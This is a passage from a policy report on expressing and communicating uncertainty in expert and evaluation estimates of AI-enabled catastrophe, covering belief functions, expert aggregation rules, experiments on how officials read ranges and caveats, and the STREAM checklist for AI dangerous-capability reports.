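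Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses. A US terrorism insurance programme set a precedent by asking insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a specified street corner in Atlanta. Separating the teams makes it harder for the people who invented a scenario to exaggerate its probability. The method could lengthen the list of known dangers, but it still produces probabilities, and only for events that somebody has imagined.

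Lohn, whose die with unseen faces introduced Belief and Plausibility, would have each expert report three numbers that sum to one: certainty that the event will happen ($C$), certainty that it will not ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). Belief is then $C$, Plausibility is $C + I$, and probability, as with the die, is $C/(C+N)$. His main example is a stated probability of 0.25 for an AI catastrophe, which fits the first two triplets below.

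| $[C, N, I]$ | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 |

An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and thinks the evidence is mostly against a catastrophe, while an expert with the second has almost no evidence either way. The last two triplets show that the "concerned" and "skeptical" forecasters, whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250, could in principle have had the same Belief but disagreed about the evidence *against* a catastrophe and about how much they did not know. Lohn doubts that this fully explains the difference, because the concerned group also gave reasons to expect a catastrophe, such as the precedent of more intelligent species wiping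 out less intelligent ones.

The conversion to probability is the weak part of the proposal. Since the formula ignores $I$, the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] has a probability of 1, so even a tiny amount of evidence for a catastrophe makes it certain if there is no evidence against it. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give about 0.5 for this triplet, and also for the second triplet, which the formula puts at 0.25. An official who wants the triplet should therefore ask for all three numbers and not convert them. It is also unclear what 0.003 of certainty means here, because nobody can count the pieces of evidence that a complete case about AI catastrophe would contain, as they could count the faces of a die.

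### The Bayesian reply

Defenders of ordinary probability, often called Bayesians, answer that it can already express ignorance. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, considers someone who is unsure which probability is right and assigns a second-order probability to each candidate. For a choice between actions, only the weighted average matters:

$$P(\text{event}) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

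where $p_i$ is a candidate probability and $w_i$ is the weight on it. Anyone whose betting odds differed from this average could be led into bets against themselves. Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually, although he accepts that they can reflect a person's willingness to change their mind.

In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) explains how to measure that willingness. A probability is firm if nothing that is reasonably likely to be true would change it much. Pearl compares an ordinary coin with one from a dishonest gambler. Suppose the gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. Both coins have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, and a sensible person would bet the same way on both. But the estimate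 for the gambler's coin is less firm, because learning that the coin is biased would move it to 40% or 60%, and there is practically no such possibility for the ordinary coin.

The same approach works for Lohn's 0.25. One expert may put the chance of an attack at 25% and know of nothing that would change that estimate. Another may think an attack is 97% likely if a particular safeguard fails and 1% likely otherwise, and give the safeguard a 25% chance of failing. The second expert's estimate also averages to 25%, but with it the official knows which safeguard to investigate.

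Pearl also gives an example where Belief and Plausibility work badly. A faulty machine makes 49% of its coins with two heads, 49% with two tails and 2% normal. The chance of heads is exactly 50%, so the triplet is [0.5, 0.5, 0], with no ignorance. But if a coin lands heads once, the chance that it lands heads again rises to 99%. Unlike the triplet, a distribution over probabilities shows how easily new evidence could change the 50%.

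The objection to the Bayesian reply is that somebody has to supply the weights. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why an analyst who is unsure of a probability should be sure of the probability of that probability. A small error in the weights can change a decision, as an error in the original probability can. In the earlier safeguards example, they were worth buying with equal weights on success rates of 0.1 and 0.5. If the weight on 0.5 is only 35%, the expected damage falls to 24 units, just below the safeguards' cost of 25, so they are no longer worth buying.

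A distribution is more useful when an expert can name what would change the estimate. If no expert can, its weights are mostly made up, and a wide gap between Belief and Plausibility represents the uncertainty more honestly.

### When sources conflict

A single probability can hide whether two experts are well informed but disagree, or whether neither knows much. Belief theory distinguishes these cases. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making*, call conflict between sources "discord" and a lack of evidence "vacuity". Combining the experts' triplets is supposed to preserve this difference, but the result depends heavily on the method.

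Dempster's rule, the classic method, multiplies the two experts' numbers, adds up the products on which the experts agree, discards those that conflict, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Yager's rule instead counts the conflicting products as ignorance. Both rules assume the experts are independent sources of evidence. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is closer to an average, for experts who have read the same material. The table shows the result of each method for his example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe.

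| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Dempster's rule can produce a combined figure above both experts' figures or far below both, depending on what they meant by the remaining probability, which they left unstated.

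The best-known difficulty is an example by Lotfi Zadeh, for which *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* gives the numbers. In its medical version, one doctor is 90% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a tumour 10%. A second doctor is 90% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 10%. Each completely rules out the other's main diagnosis. They agree only on the tumour, with a product of $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, and the other 0.99 is conflict. Dempster's rule then gives

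$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99} = 1$$

so the patient certainly has the disease that both doctors thought unlikely. The result stays at 1 however small a chance they give the tumour, as *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) points out. Yager's rule gives the tumour 0.01 and assigns 0.99 to ignorance, which is a much better description of what the patient knows.

Defenders of Dempster's rule usually reply that an analyst should check how much the sources conflict before using the rule, that the list of diagnoses may be incomplete, or that one of the doctors may be unreliable. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, which favours a rival rule, argues that none of these replies fixes the rule when conflict is high.

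Much of the problem, though, arises because each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero. If each moved just one percentage point from their own main diagnosis to the other's, Dempster's rule would give the tumour 36% and the other two diseases 32% each. With the original numbers, ordinary Bayesian multiplication would also make the tumour certain. An analyst should therefore question any expert who gives an outcome no chance, and should report the amount of conflict between experts alongside any combined figure.

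### Reporting disagreement

Averaging experts' estimates can produce a result that no expert believes. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attempts a year with a 1% success rate, and another expects 100 attempts with a 10% success rate. Both expect ten successful attacks. An analyst who averages each factor before multiplying gets 550 attempts and a 5.5% success rate, or about 30 successful attacks. The SaferAI simulation avoids this by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time.

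That keeps the disagreement in the spread of the curve but, as with the two forecasting panels, the spread alone does not show whether the experts form separate camps. The report should also give each expert's estimate and range, and explain the largest difference. For example: "Six of the nine experts put average annual damage at about $40 million. Three put it at about $450 million, because they expect AI to bring in many new attackers. All nine gave similar success rates." The average of the nine estimates is about $180 million, a figure none of the experts gave. The explanation shows that evidence about new attackers would be more useful than another test of success rates. Murray and colleagues recommend finding the disagreement that most affects the result for the same reason.

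Some apparent disagreements between experts are mistakes. In the ransomware study, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. An analyst should ask the experts about such answers before reporting them as a minority view.

Weighting experts by their stated confidence would be risky too. If experts allowed for the chance that the group was right, those furthest from the group's average would give the widest ranges. But the correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. A six-to-three split among nine volunteers also does not show that two-thirds of the field holds the majority view.

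### What the official has to add

No method makes the decision by itself. Each leaves the official with something different to supply:

| What the official receives | What the official must add |
|---|---|
| One probability | The costs of acting and of not acting |
| A distribution over probabilities | Those costs, and a view on whether to wait for better evidence |
| Belief and Plausibility | Those costs, and a rule for acting when the two numbers are far apart |
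| A curve of average annual damage | A limit on acceptable damage, and an estimate of how bad a single year could be |
| Scenarios with underwriters' estimates | A judgement about harms that nobody has imagined |

The rule for acting on Belief and Plausibility is the hardest of these to choose. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the expected damage from an attack that costs 100 units is between 0.1 and 99.7, a range too wide to show whether spending 25 on safeguards is worthwhile. An official who always plans for the upper number will pay to prevent almost anything that nobody has studied, while one who always plans for the lower number will not prepare for a new threat until there is strong evidence for it. A sensible rule would depend on whether the harm is reversible and how soon better evidence could arrive, but these are policy judgements that the experts' triplets do not contain.

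An official using a risk model has to choose which quantity to limit. US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite as a precedent, limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. A cyber equivalent might cap average annual damage at $150 million. That cap would permit sabotage that costs $1 billion once a decade, since the average is $100 million a year. A government that could not absorb a $1 billion loss would need to limit the probability of losing that much in a year instead.

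## Experiments on how readers take statements of uncertainty

A range or caveat helps an official only if the official understands it roughly as the author meant it. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tested how people respond to such statements, mostly with members of the public and sometimes with officials. The topics included unemployment figures, sea-level predictions, school programmes and a hostage rescue. None of the experiments described here used results from an AI evaluation, so applying their findings to one involves some guesswork.

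### Ranges and verbal caveats

Evaluators may fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce their credibility. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, using four online experiments with 4,249 people in the United Kingdom and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some of those who read about unemployment saw only the official estimate, 1,484,000 people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how uncertain the number seemed, and how far they trusted it and the people who wrote the report. The trust ratings went from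 1 to 7. Averaged over the three topics, the results were:

| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by about a point, or 0.75 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a single sentence. The range lowered it by 0.21 points, which could be chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four online experiments, however, the range did lower trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.55 for the caveat. Trust in the source fell by 0.21 with the caveat and hardly changed with the range.

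The range and the caveat differed in precision as well as in format. Readers who saw the range learned that the error was about 5% either way, while those who saw the caveat had to guess its size. They may have distrusted the caveat more because it was vague than because it was in words. In either case, an evaluator who can calculate a range has good reason to print it instead of writing that "results are subject to uncertainty".

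The second experiment made the range half or twice as wide for some readers and changed the caveat to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. Less encouragingly, the size of the uncertainty made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed, though the p-value was 0.055, so there may be a small effect. Readers noticed the range but seemed to pay little attention to its width. If officials do the same, an interval from 7% to 65% will worry them barely more than one from 28% to 32%. The participants had no context for judging whether a range was wide. A report could provide that context by saying which questions the interval is too wide to settle.

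In the third experiment, readers were told that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Their trust in the number dropped significantly when the text added "±99,000", but not when it gave the same information as a "range between 17,000 and 215,000". The experiment did not establish that the two formats differ in effect, so it only weakly supports writing out both ends of a range. Readers found the number no more uncertain when it was described as "estimated" than when it came with no warning. An evaluator who writes "an estimated 30% success rate" therefore probably does not convey any uncertainty to the reader.

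In the fourth experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,050 adults read a figure for net migration from the EU. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the number less in every version, but the range and the caveat affected them in about the same way as everyone else. They did not seem to use the admission of uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss a figure they disliked.

The field test ran on 15 October 2019 in a BBC article about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Visitors saw the figure alone, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers of the last version thought the figure slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as the other readers did. This supports using ranges outside the laboratory, although people chose whether to take the survey and already thought well of the statisticians.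 The test provides no evidence about the explicit caveat, because no version of the article contained one.

Ranges did not increase trust in any of the five experiments. But a fall in trust is not always bad. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that someone who had not realised a number was uncertain is right to trust it less after learning that it is. A government should want its readers to trust a score from ten runs of one hacking exercise less once they see its range.

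### Uncertainty that nobody can bound

Evaluators can give a range for only some kinds of uncertainty, and usually not for uncertainty caused by weak elicitation. Van der Bles and colleagues did not test statements about the quality of the underlying evidence, and they name this as a question for future research.

For *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe and colleagues gave a representative national sample of Americans predictions of how global warming would affect sea level. One group saw only the most likely outcome, another also saw the worst case, and a third saw both the best and the worst case. Giving both cases increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of their message, but giving only the worst case did not.

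Some participants who saw both ends of the range also read that storm surges would cause unpredictable damage. The researchers report in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that this undermined the benefit of giving the range. In a statement on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, they said that such gains "may be nullified" when scientists admit that the full consequences cannot be quantified.

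Howe suggested in Stanford News (2019) that scientists could highlight uncertainty that has predictable bounds without overwhelming the public with uncertainty that nobody can quantify. This may help persuade people about sea levels, but it is bad advice for reporting a dangerous-capability evaluation. An evaluator who followed it would report the sampling interval but not the weak elicitation, and readers might trust the report more because of its false precision. The experiment measured trust and acceptance, not whether readers understood the risk accurately.

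The result still suggests that evaluators who add an honest sentence about weak elicitation should expect to lose some of the goodwill they gained by reporting an interval. The one-sided statement did not help, which matters because many evaluation results are one-sided. For example, "at least 38%, and possibly much more" gives the reader only one end of a range. The two cases are only loosely similar, though, because the Americans in the one-sided condition knew how bad things could get, and the reader of a lower bound does not.

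The American experiment found that giving a range increased trust, but the British experiments did not. The difference might come from the subject, since people may expect a forecast to be uncertain and be surprised when an unemployment figure is. It might also come from the country. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) ran an international survey experiment on pandemic statistics with 10,519 participants. The published version, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, reports that people in different countries responded to uncertainty differently. The paper leaves open how people respond to very wide ranges, which tests with few runs often produce. Some earlier research suggests people trust such ranges less.

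### "I am 80% sure" and "there is an 80% chance"

People use different phrases for uncertainty that comes from ignorance and uncertainty that comes from chance. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, looked for evidence of this in everyday language. An abstract for a talk on the same thesis, ERIM's *Two Faces of Subjective Uncertainty*, gives examples. People tend to say "I am 80% sure that…" or "I am reasonably confident that…" when they attribute their uncertainty to gaps in their knowledge. Phrases such as "there is an 80% chance that…" suggest that they attribute it to randomness in the world.

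This distinction could easily get lost in an evaluation report. "There is a 30% chance that the AI model completes the attack" naturally describes three successes in ten runs. Suppose the evaluator instead thinks it 30% likely that the model has an ability that the tests failed to draw out. The model may then be able to do the task nearly every time or not at all, and a better test could show which. If the evaluator writes "there is a 30% chance that the model can do this", a reader may imagine a model that succeeds on three attempts in ten. "We are about 30% sure that the model can do this" fits the second case better.

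The choice of phrase also affects how knowledgeable a speaker seems. Experts seem more knowledgeable when they use phrases like "I am certain" than when they talk about probabilities in the world, and the reverse is true for lay speakers. So an evaluator who switches to "we are 80% sure" to make the kind of uncertainty clear might also seem better informed. But these habits of speech are only tendencies, and readers may miss the difference between "sure" and "chance". It is safer to add a sentence saying whether another test could settle the question.

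### Words against numbers

Many governments describe likelihood with words from an official scale, but the meanings readers give those words vary a lot. For one of their analyses in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) converted words into numbers using a review by Mosteller and Youtz of how people usually interpret such terms. This gave about 16% for "unlikely" and about 8% for "very unlikely".

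On a US intelligence scale with seven equal steps from 0 to 100%, "unlikely" covers 29% to 43% and "very unlikely" 14% to 29%. An analyst who follows that scale and writes "unlikely" to mean 35% may leave the reader thinking of 16%. The mismatch is smaller for "likely", which people take to mean 69% and which covers 57% to 71% on the scale. The worst misunderstandings are therefore at the low end, where most judgements about rare and severe harm belong. When researchers derived a scale from how people use the terms, readers understood it better than the scales of the UN climate panel and of American and British intelligence.

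Even if everybody agreed on what a word meant, it would still cover a range of probabilities, so using it in place of a number can lose information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasters' numbers into classes like those that the words stand for made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions must have contained information. This result counts against the argument, made by defenders of vague terms, that nothing is lost because nobody can predict world events to the nearest few percentage points.

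A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster states $m$, the average score is

$$p(1-p) + (m-p)^2$$

so rounding $p$ to $m$ costs $(m-p)^2$. Suppose that one capability has a 1% chance of causing an attack and another has a 13% chance. The seven-step scale calls both "remote", with a midpoint of about 7%. Rounding to the midpoint costs only 0.0036 in each case, which looks trivial.

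The loss to the official can be much greater. If an attack would do 100 units of damage and safeguards cost 5, the safeguards are worth buying when the probability of an attack is above 5%. An official who knew the probabilities would buy them only against the second danger, but one who heard both dangers called "remote" would have to treat them the same way.

This argument depends on the forecasters being able to tell 1% from 13%. People in a forecasting tournament answer many questions and find out how they did, but an evaluator judging whether AI will help someone build a biological weapon gets almost no such feedback. So although the 888,328 forecasts are good evidence that numbers aren't always spurious in international affairs, they are weaker evidence that an evaluator's 13% is better than "remote".

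### Do numbers make writers overconfident?

Stating uncertainty in numbers may help readers but still harm the writer. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked 208 national security officials and 1,561 members of the public 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Respondents answered in percentages in one half of the experiment and with the seven terms in the other.

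Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who answered in words. Their answers were more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the others. Someone who is fairly sure may write 95% without much thought, while "very likely" covers probabilities well below that.

The 14% depends on how the researchers translated the words into numbers, and falls to between 6% and 8% with two other translations. It also came mainly from the weakest forecasters. Among officials with better than median scores, the two groups did not differ significantly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a later and much larger survey, found no meaningful difference between officials who answered in words and those who answered in numbers. The 14% result therefore does not justify keeping numbers out of a report, but it is a reason to train the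 people who produce them.

That survey collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, who came from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. Each official judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score on those answers works out at

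$$0.57 \times 0.1^2 + 0.43 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.35$$

so they would have done better by writing 50% every time. When they gave a statement a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. They were therefore too sure in both directions, but more inclined to accept false statements than to reject true ones. They were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys.

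These were quick answers to a survey, and considered judgements can be better. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were systematically underconfident. An evaluation team that spends weeks on a judgement may resemble those analysts more than the surveyed officials, but an official who reads the team's report in ten minutes is closer to the survey respondents. Two minutes of training, which even a busy minister could fit in, significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

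### A hostage rescue in words and in percentages

Critics often object that percentages look scientific and so encourage decision-makers to act on thin evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also tested this. Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting an insurgency, with the chances expressed either in words or in percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information.

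Using percentages instead of words did not increase support for action in any group. Among the public, percentages lowered support by 0.45 points. In the main sample of 208 officials, the overall change was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Among a second group of 199 officials, who read only the hostage scenario, support for action was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Both changes are about half a standard deviation.

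The 208 officials in the main sample also supported the same version of the hostage rescue less when they saw percentages (by 0.92 points, p = 0.03), but none of the other eight versions they saw produced a significant difference. The effect for that version is unlikely to be a fluke, since it appeared in two groups. However, there is little sign that percentages make officials more cautious in general.

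Another possible explanation is that participants who saw percentages read about a riskier mission, because the percentages didn't match the usual meanings of the words. In the written version, the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound, and troops were "very likely" to retrieve them if so. The numerical version gave 65% and 80%, which makes a 52% chance of success. With the usual meanings from Mosteller and Youtz, 69% and 85%, the written version implies 59%. The difference is larger for the risk of wounding or killing civilians, which was 35% in the numerical version and "unlikely" in the written one, a word people usually take to mean about 16%.

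If that is what happened, the experiment shows more about the danger of stating probabilities in words than about the psychology of numbers. Two officials would have made different decisions about the same raid because one heard "unlikely" and the other heard 35%. On either explanation, the experiment does not support the fear that percentages push officials into action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser add that caution is not always the better choice.

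### Whether policymakers use the interval

Someone who reads a new test result usually has an opinion already. How far the result should change it depends on how precise the result is, and Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people make that adjustment. If both the old opinion and the new result follow bell curves, the correct rule is

$$\text{new} = \text{old} + k\,(\text{result} - \text{old}), \qquad k = \frac{v_{\text{old}}^2}{v_{\text{old}}^2 + v_{\text{result}}^2}$$

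where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the standard deviation of the old opinion and $v_{\text{result}}$ is the standard error of the result. Take an official who expects a school programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1. A study finds 4 points. If its 95% interval is about 2 points either side, its standard error is 1, so $k$ is 0.5 and the official should now expect 3 points. If the interval is about 5 points either side, the standard error is 2.5, $k$ falls to 0.14, and the official should expect only 2.3.

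The 400 participants came from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, meaning government programme officers and similar staff. The rest worked for aid agencies or did research. Participants gave their expectations as a full spread of probabilities before and after seeing invented study results with narrow, wide or no intervals.

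Vivalt and Coville conclude that people were relatively insensitive to the intervals. In a simulation with six new studies, a typical participant would end up with a 95% range 31% narrower than the correct one. The evidence is weaker than that figure makes it seem, because their direct comparison of wide and narrow intervals was significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. Also, only 55% of the participants' implied values of $k$ were between 0 and 1, so many people were either following some other rule or struggling with the task.

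In another part of the study, participants did respond to precision. After seeing results from actual studies, 308 of them divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. When the results on cash transfers had wide intervals, people gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and gave research 5.7 points more. Sending money to research is a sensible response to an imprecise result. Judging by both parts of the study, people notice a wide interval and act on it, but probably do not discount the result as much as they should.

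Participants also gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. An official who hopes to approve the release of an AI system might therefore be too easily reassured by a null result. But it is unclear what counts as good news to someone whose job is to look for threats.

A follow-up with 877 online workers tested other ways to express precision. Participants could spend up to 100 tokens on the results of a study. Given their own stated beliefs, they should have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise study on offer and 5 for the least precise. They offered 22 and 17 when they saw 95% intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes, which is closer but still far off. They also paid more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% interval, although the two contain the same information. Nine in ten workers failed the screening questions, so less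 attentive readers would presumably do worse.

This is a reason to write "three of ten runs" beside an interval, or even instead of one. Giving the number of runs is riskier when the main uncertainty is about elicitation, because a reader who responds strongly to sample size could trust a thousand runs with a poor scaffold more than ten with a good one. A report that gives the number of runs should describe the set-up in the same sentence.

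### From these participants to a minister

The evidence on trust applies least directly to ministers. The experiments on ranges, caveats and unpredictable storm surges all used members of the public, who encountered the source only once and had no decision to make. A minister's trust in a testing institute also depends on its past record, who runs it and what other advisers say. Preferring a range to a vague caveat in a briefing is reasonable because the range is more informative, but the evidence does not justify promising an institute that its standing with ministers is safe. The finding that sample sizes work better than intervals also comes only from experiments on the public.

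The findings on overconfidence and on percentages are more likely to apply to officials, because the researchers tested officials directly. Several comparisons also suggest that officials respond much as other people do. Officials and the public mostly reacted alike in the experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, although the officials were better at estimating probabilities. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias among policymakers, aid staff and researchers, but with only about 84 policymakers, they could have missed a fairly large one.

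Most of the security officials were mid-career officers, and the policymakers at the World Bank workshops were often technical staff. None of the participants was a minister. Vivalt and Coville argue that including technical staff makes their sample more relevant, because senior people often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from such staff. An adviser who pays too little attention to an interval may leave it out of the minister's briefing.

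A government could test its own briefings at little cost. Four military education programmes included the survey behind *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* in their courses in return for individual feedback to participants, and in most year groups more than 90% took part. A testing institute could give such a class a mock evaluation with a score and an interval, adding a sentence about weak elicitation to the page for half of the class. It could then ask everyone how capable they think the AI model is and whether they would pay for another test.

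## What published evaluation reports disclose

An adviser can pass on an interval or a number of runs only if the evaluator published it. With each major model, most leading AI companies release a report, usually called a system card or model card, that includes results from dangerous-capability evaluations. These reports often leave out information that a reader needs to judge how uncertain the results are. Many officials will first hear of a result through news coverage, which may omit some of this information even when the evaluator published it.

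### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for these reports after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The first version, from August 2025, covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

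| Group | Criteria | Some of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of test items; how far graders agree with each other |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact version of the AI model; safeguards active during the test; elicitation techniques |
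| Performance | 3 | Average or maximum score; uncertainty measures and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What would falsify the conclusions; predictions; time allowed for interpreting results; notable disagreements |

No single test needs all 28, because some criteria apply only if there is a human baseline and others only if there is not.

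A single criterion covers both uncertainty measures and the number of runs. A reader who has both can check the sampling error, but other criteria cover most of the sources of error that an interval doesn't capture. The safeguards criterion, for example, matters because a company that tests an AI model only with its safeguards on may make the model look less dangerous than it would be once someone gets around them.

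The rule-in and rule-out criterion limits how freely a company can interpret its own results. Suppose a company says before testing that a score below the expert average would rule out a dangerous capability. If the AI model then scores above that average, the company cannot easily describe the result as reassuring. Without such a statement, it can decide what the score means after seeing it. The criterion on disagreements has a similar purpose. If two of a company's six biologists thought that the AI model had crossed a threshold, an official who read only the majority's conclusion in the report would not learn of their view.

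STREAM grades the reporting, not the evaluation itself, so a poor test described in full could score higher than an excellent test summarised in one line.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time. Some other companies had published no report for their main AI model, or too little for a useful comparison. For most tests, two analysts graded the report independently and settled their differences in a group meeting. They then sent their conclusions to the companies for comment.

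The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. The best result for any test in the Claude Opus 4 report was 11 of 23, and in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report it was 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and eight were fully met. Each company could therefore have improved its report by adopting reporting practices its competitors already used.

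None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. Among other things, they lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation and specific conditions that would falsify the company's conclusions. An official could learn what an AI model scored, but not how hard the company had tried to get a higher score or what result would have changed its conclusions.

All three reports included results from a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. The Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals, so readers could see the sampling error, but it gave no human expert scores to compare with the result. The other two reports gave expert scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

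The o3 report also shows how a score can depend on the format of the questions. OpenAI used a version of the test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the AI model has to pick out every correct answer. In SecureBio's tests of that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the version OpenAI used may have been too easy to show the improvement. A confidence interval around the 59% would not have revealed this problem.

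Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six tests. They found that the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But they note that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison favors Gemini.

Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. If these are independent draws from a larger pool, a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 17 points. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the questions test factual recall or project planning.

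Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, so they were grading reports against their own standard. The reports came out before STREAM existed, so the results are a baseline for spring 2025 and do not show whether companies later adopted the standard. They did not grade human uplift studies or expert red-teaming. Kaur's more recent check of nine public reports suggests that exact counts of harmful outputs and trials were still mostly missing.

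### Withheld details and outside attestation

Companies have reasons for omitting details from these reports. Some details, such as a prompt that draws out dangerous instructions, could help an attacker directly, and others could draw attention to a promising method. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later AI models, which may then score well from memory. McCaslin and colleagues add that companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules, which explains many omissions but does not justify them.

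When details are sensitive, STREAM recommends that the company leave them out of the report, show them to an independent third party such as a state testing institute, and include a statement from that party. Reed and colleagues gave credit for withheld details if the company had done this. Companies can often publish more than they do, such as a sample question with part of it blacked out. Releasing one question reveals little about the rest of a private test.

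The value of a third-party attestation depends on what the third party saw and what it is free to write. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR was able to tell readers that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. This was more informative, though less reassuring, than a bare statement that METR had reviewed the evidence. A state institute that relies on a company's consent may also be reluctant to criticise the company.

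Secrecy is much easier to justify for test questions than for statistics about how the test was run. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous could help somebody do it, but the number of runs, the width of an uncertainty interval or the share of answers that experts regraded could not. An official can reasonably accept that a company will not publish its prompts, but should be much less willing to accept a percentage reported without the total it was calculated from.

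### Twelve runs of Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date. Unlike "The Last Ones", which Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker.

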